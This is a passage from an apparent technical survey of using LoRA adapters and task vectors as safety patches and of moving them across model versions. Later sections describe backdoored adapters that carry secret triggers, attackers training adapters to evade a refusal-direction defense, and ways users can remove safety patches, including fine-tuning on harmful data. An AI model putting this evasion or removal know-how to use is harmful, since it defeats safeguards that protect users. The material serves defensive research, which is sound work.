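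*LiveLoRA* (2026) avoids this by placing adapters only in the model's final block, so everything below that block is the same for every version of the adapter. The method also keeps the A matrices for keys and values fixed, so the server can update the stored results for a new B without rerunning the earlier layers. However, adapting only the final block limits what a patch can do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that changes to the middle layers were the most effective for safety, so a safety patch in the final block might be weaker.

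Per-request switching raises another difficulty when customers already have adapters for their own tasks. To add a safety patch, an operator could combine it with each customer's adapter, which means making and testing one combination per customer. Merging the patch into the shared base model would take only one step, but every customer's adapter would then run on weights it wasn't trained for.

### Why a patch depends on its base model

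Training fits an adapter's A matrix to the activations of one particular model, and its B matrix to how that model's later layers use the adapter's output. Both the activations and the later layers' behavior can change when the developer releases a new version.

Sometimes an old adapter doesn't fit the new model. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24 and replaces three of every four attention layers with a different type. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 to 248,000 entries. As a result, many of the matrices in an adapter trained for Qwen3-1.7B have no counterpart in Qwen3.5-2B.

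An adapter may work less well on an updated model, even if the architecture is the same. Chen and colleagues trained personal adapters to tag films as a particular user would, then copied them from Qwen3-4B to an updated version with the same architecture. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points, and 18 of the 19 users got worse results. The update also changed 23% of the answers that had been right before. For a safety patch, such changes would be more worrying than the drop in average accuracy, because the average refusal rate could change only slightly even if the model now answers many requests it used to refuse.

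In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B further on four kinds of text in turn. An old adapter always performed worse on the updated models than on the original, but it was still better than no adapter.

The best strength for the adapter can change too. After another update to the base model, adding the old adapter at its usual strength gave 35.6% accuracy at sorting news posts by topic. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy to 77.2% by multiplying the adapter by 1.9 and the base model's update by 0.6. Scaling down the update gives up part of it, so their method used this only as a starting point for further training.

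Retraining every adapter is the reliable solution when the base model changes, but it can take a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four GPU-hours each would take 8,000 GPU-hours for every new base model. Their method reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

### Moving a task vector to a new version

Several teams have tried to reuse old task vectors without retraining. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a CLIP image model on a task, then added the task vector to a second CLIP model that had the same architecture but different training data.

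The two models' neurons may be in different orders, as when averaging unrelated networks, so the task vector changes the wrong ones. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore reorder the vector before adding it. They first pair up attention heads (groups of neurons that work together) by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which stay the same when rows or columns change places. They then match the neurons within each pair. The procedure needs no data or training, and the same reordering works for every task vector made from the old model.

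The table shows the new model's accuracy without a vector, and the change in percentage points after adding one.

| | Satellite images | Textures | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model alone | 49.02% | 47.50% | 43.42% | 45.97% |
| Old vector added directly | −7.62 | −0.15 | −5.39 | −22.00 |
| Reordered vector added | +4.95 | +0.21 | +1.10 | +3.64 |

Reordering turned a loss into a gain on all four tasks, but the gains were small. Fine-tuning had brought the old model to well above 95% on every task except textures, so the reordered vector recovered only about a tenth of what fine-tuning could achieve on satellite images. A safety patch that kept so little of its effect would be nearly useless. Using ten labeled images per category to set the vector's strength in each layer raised the gain on satellite images to 10 points.

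In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) got much better results with language models, without any reordering. They took the difference between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | School math | Competition math | Science (GPQA) | Following instructions |
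|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 36.4 |
| Base plus the 3.0 vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 83.3 |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 80.5 |

With the old vector, the new model had almost everything it needed to follow instructions, but the competition math scores show that it lacked the improvements Meta had since made to its instruction tuning.

A second experiment suggests why this worked so much better than it did for CLIP. Lin and colleagues took five intermediate versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from its training. They fine-tuned each one on the same math data and moved the resulting vectors between them. These are the school math scores after adding each vector to the final checkpoint:

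| Source of the vector | Score |
|---|---|
| No vector | 65.5 |
| Early in the main training stage | 19.6 |
| Midway through the main stage | 17.3 |
| End of the main stage | 70.3 |
| Midway through the second stage | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning the final checkpoint itself | 75.5 |

A vector from a closely related model worked as well as fresh fine-tuning, while one from a distantly related model severely damaged the recipient's existing math ability. The two Llama versions were apparently similar enough for a vector to transfer. The CLIP models came from separate training runs, so their weights had much less in common.

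A developer should also check whether the new release still needs the patch. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 for three languages and added the resulting vectors to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. The score for Turkish rose from 27.7 to 43.2, but the score for Sinhala fell from 33.0 to 32.3 because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

The main tests cover math, science, general knowledge and following instructions. They do not show whether refusal behavior also moves to the new version, though the vector from Meta's instruction tuning should contain that behavior.

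Later methods are designed for moving task vectors between less similar models. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses the new model's gradients to filter the old model's task vector. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) moves vectors between models of different sizes, for example from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, and reports consistent improvements.

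Chen and colleagues train a new adapter for the new base model instead of moving the old weights. Their system runs the old model with its adapter on a set of inputs, records the answers, and trains the new adapter to reproduce them. In the film-tagging test, this kept accuracy at its earlier level across three changes of model generation and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's real labels. One transfer took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of its battery.

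The same approach would work for a refusal patch, since a developer could record how the old patched model responds to harmful and harmless prompts. The new patch would inherit the old one's mistakes, including any over-refusal. But the developer would not need to match neurons or find the original training data.

### Adapters from outside sources

Developers often download adapters that strangers published. Such an adapter can have a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

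Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, show that an ordinary test can miss a poisoned adapter. They trained adapters for school math and poisoned 5% of the training examples, using five known types of attack. On Llama-3-8B, the poisoned adapters averaged 72.27% on math problems, almost the same as the 72.33% they report for a benign model. But when the prompt contained the trigger, 76.77% of harmful requests succeeded.

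Deleting the adapter would remove the backdoor, but also the math skill. LoRA-Patch is meant to keep the skill without changing either the base model or the adapter. It relies on the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, all five poisoned adapters shifted this direction much further than a clean adapter, which shifted it only moderately.

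The defense adds a fixed vector to the activations in each of the last eight layers:

h_new = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here *b* is the base model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The vector *o* is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to *b*, also scaled to length 1. If *b* is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the perpendicular part is (0, 0.8), so *o* is (0, 1) and the layer adds (1.1, 0.6). For Llama-3-8B, the whole patch is eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Huo and colleagues made it in about 15 seconds and didn't need to know the trigger.

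The table shows the average attack success rate over the five attacks, for adapters trained on two different tasks.

| Model | Math, no defense | Math, LoRA-Patch | Common sense, no defense | Common sense, LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.77% | 38.97% | 73.54% | 42.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.74% | 40.20% | 75.36% | 60.37% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.18% | 50.11% | 78.59% | 71.12% |

With LoRA-Patch, task accuracy fell by at most about two points on average. The three other defenses compared barely reduced the success of attacks on the math adapters, so LoRA-Patch is a clear improvement. But in every case more than a third of the attacks still succeeded, and LoRA-Patch did very little to stop attacks on Mistral's common-sense adapters.

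The choice of harmless prompts and layers strongly affects the results. When Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead of math problems as the harmless prompts, the average rate on Llama-3-8B dropped to about 23%, with no loss of accuracy. Applying the vectors to all layers reduced math accuracy to zero.

An attacker who expects this defense can weaken it. Huo and colleagues trained new poisoned adapters with an extra penalty for shifting the refusal direction. LoRA-Patch cut the attack success rate of these adapters by only 21.50% in relative terms, compared with 55.58% for the earlier ones. The same penalty would presumably make a poisoned adapter harder to detect by measuring the shift.

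The patch pushes every answer toward refusal, so it could also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which math and common-sense scores would not reveal. It targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It may not work against a trigger that makes a programming assistant write insecure code, because that behavior may not involve refusal.

### Removing a safety patch on purpose

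Patches are easy to remove, which is convenient for an operator but a weakness when someone else holds the weights. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out an attached safety adapter. If the developer merged the adapter into the weights, the user can load the base model if it is public, or subtract the adapter if they have a copy. Experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues suggest that a user with neither can still undo the patch by fine-tuning the model on data that includes some harmful examples.

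The patches that Arif and colleagues want vendors to distribute have the same weakness. They help customers who want a safer model, such as a company whose chatbot has been insulting people, but they don't stop a customer who wants the unsafe behavior. When the model runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor decides which patches apply, and users can attack the patched model only through their prompts.

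### Adapters in a commercial product

Maintaining adapters outside a laboratory can mean retraining them when the underlying model changes. Apple let app developers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of the system model, so developers had to train a separate adapter for each version their users might have. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to that model between mid-2025 and June 2026.

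Apple presents adapters as a way to teach the model a specialized subject or make it follow a particular "style, format, or policy." A policy could include safety rules, but the documentation describes customization by app developers, not a company repairing a flaw in a model it has already released. Apple tells developers to test each adapter for safety. It also tells them to try prompts and external tools first, partly because adapters require retraining.

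Apple has since ended the program. According to its page, the last release of the training software is not compatible with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from Apple staff said the company no longer supports adapters as of that version. Neither the page nor the reply gives a reason.
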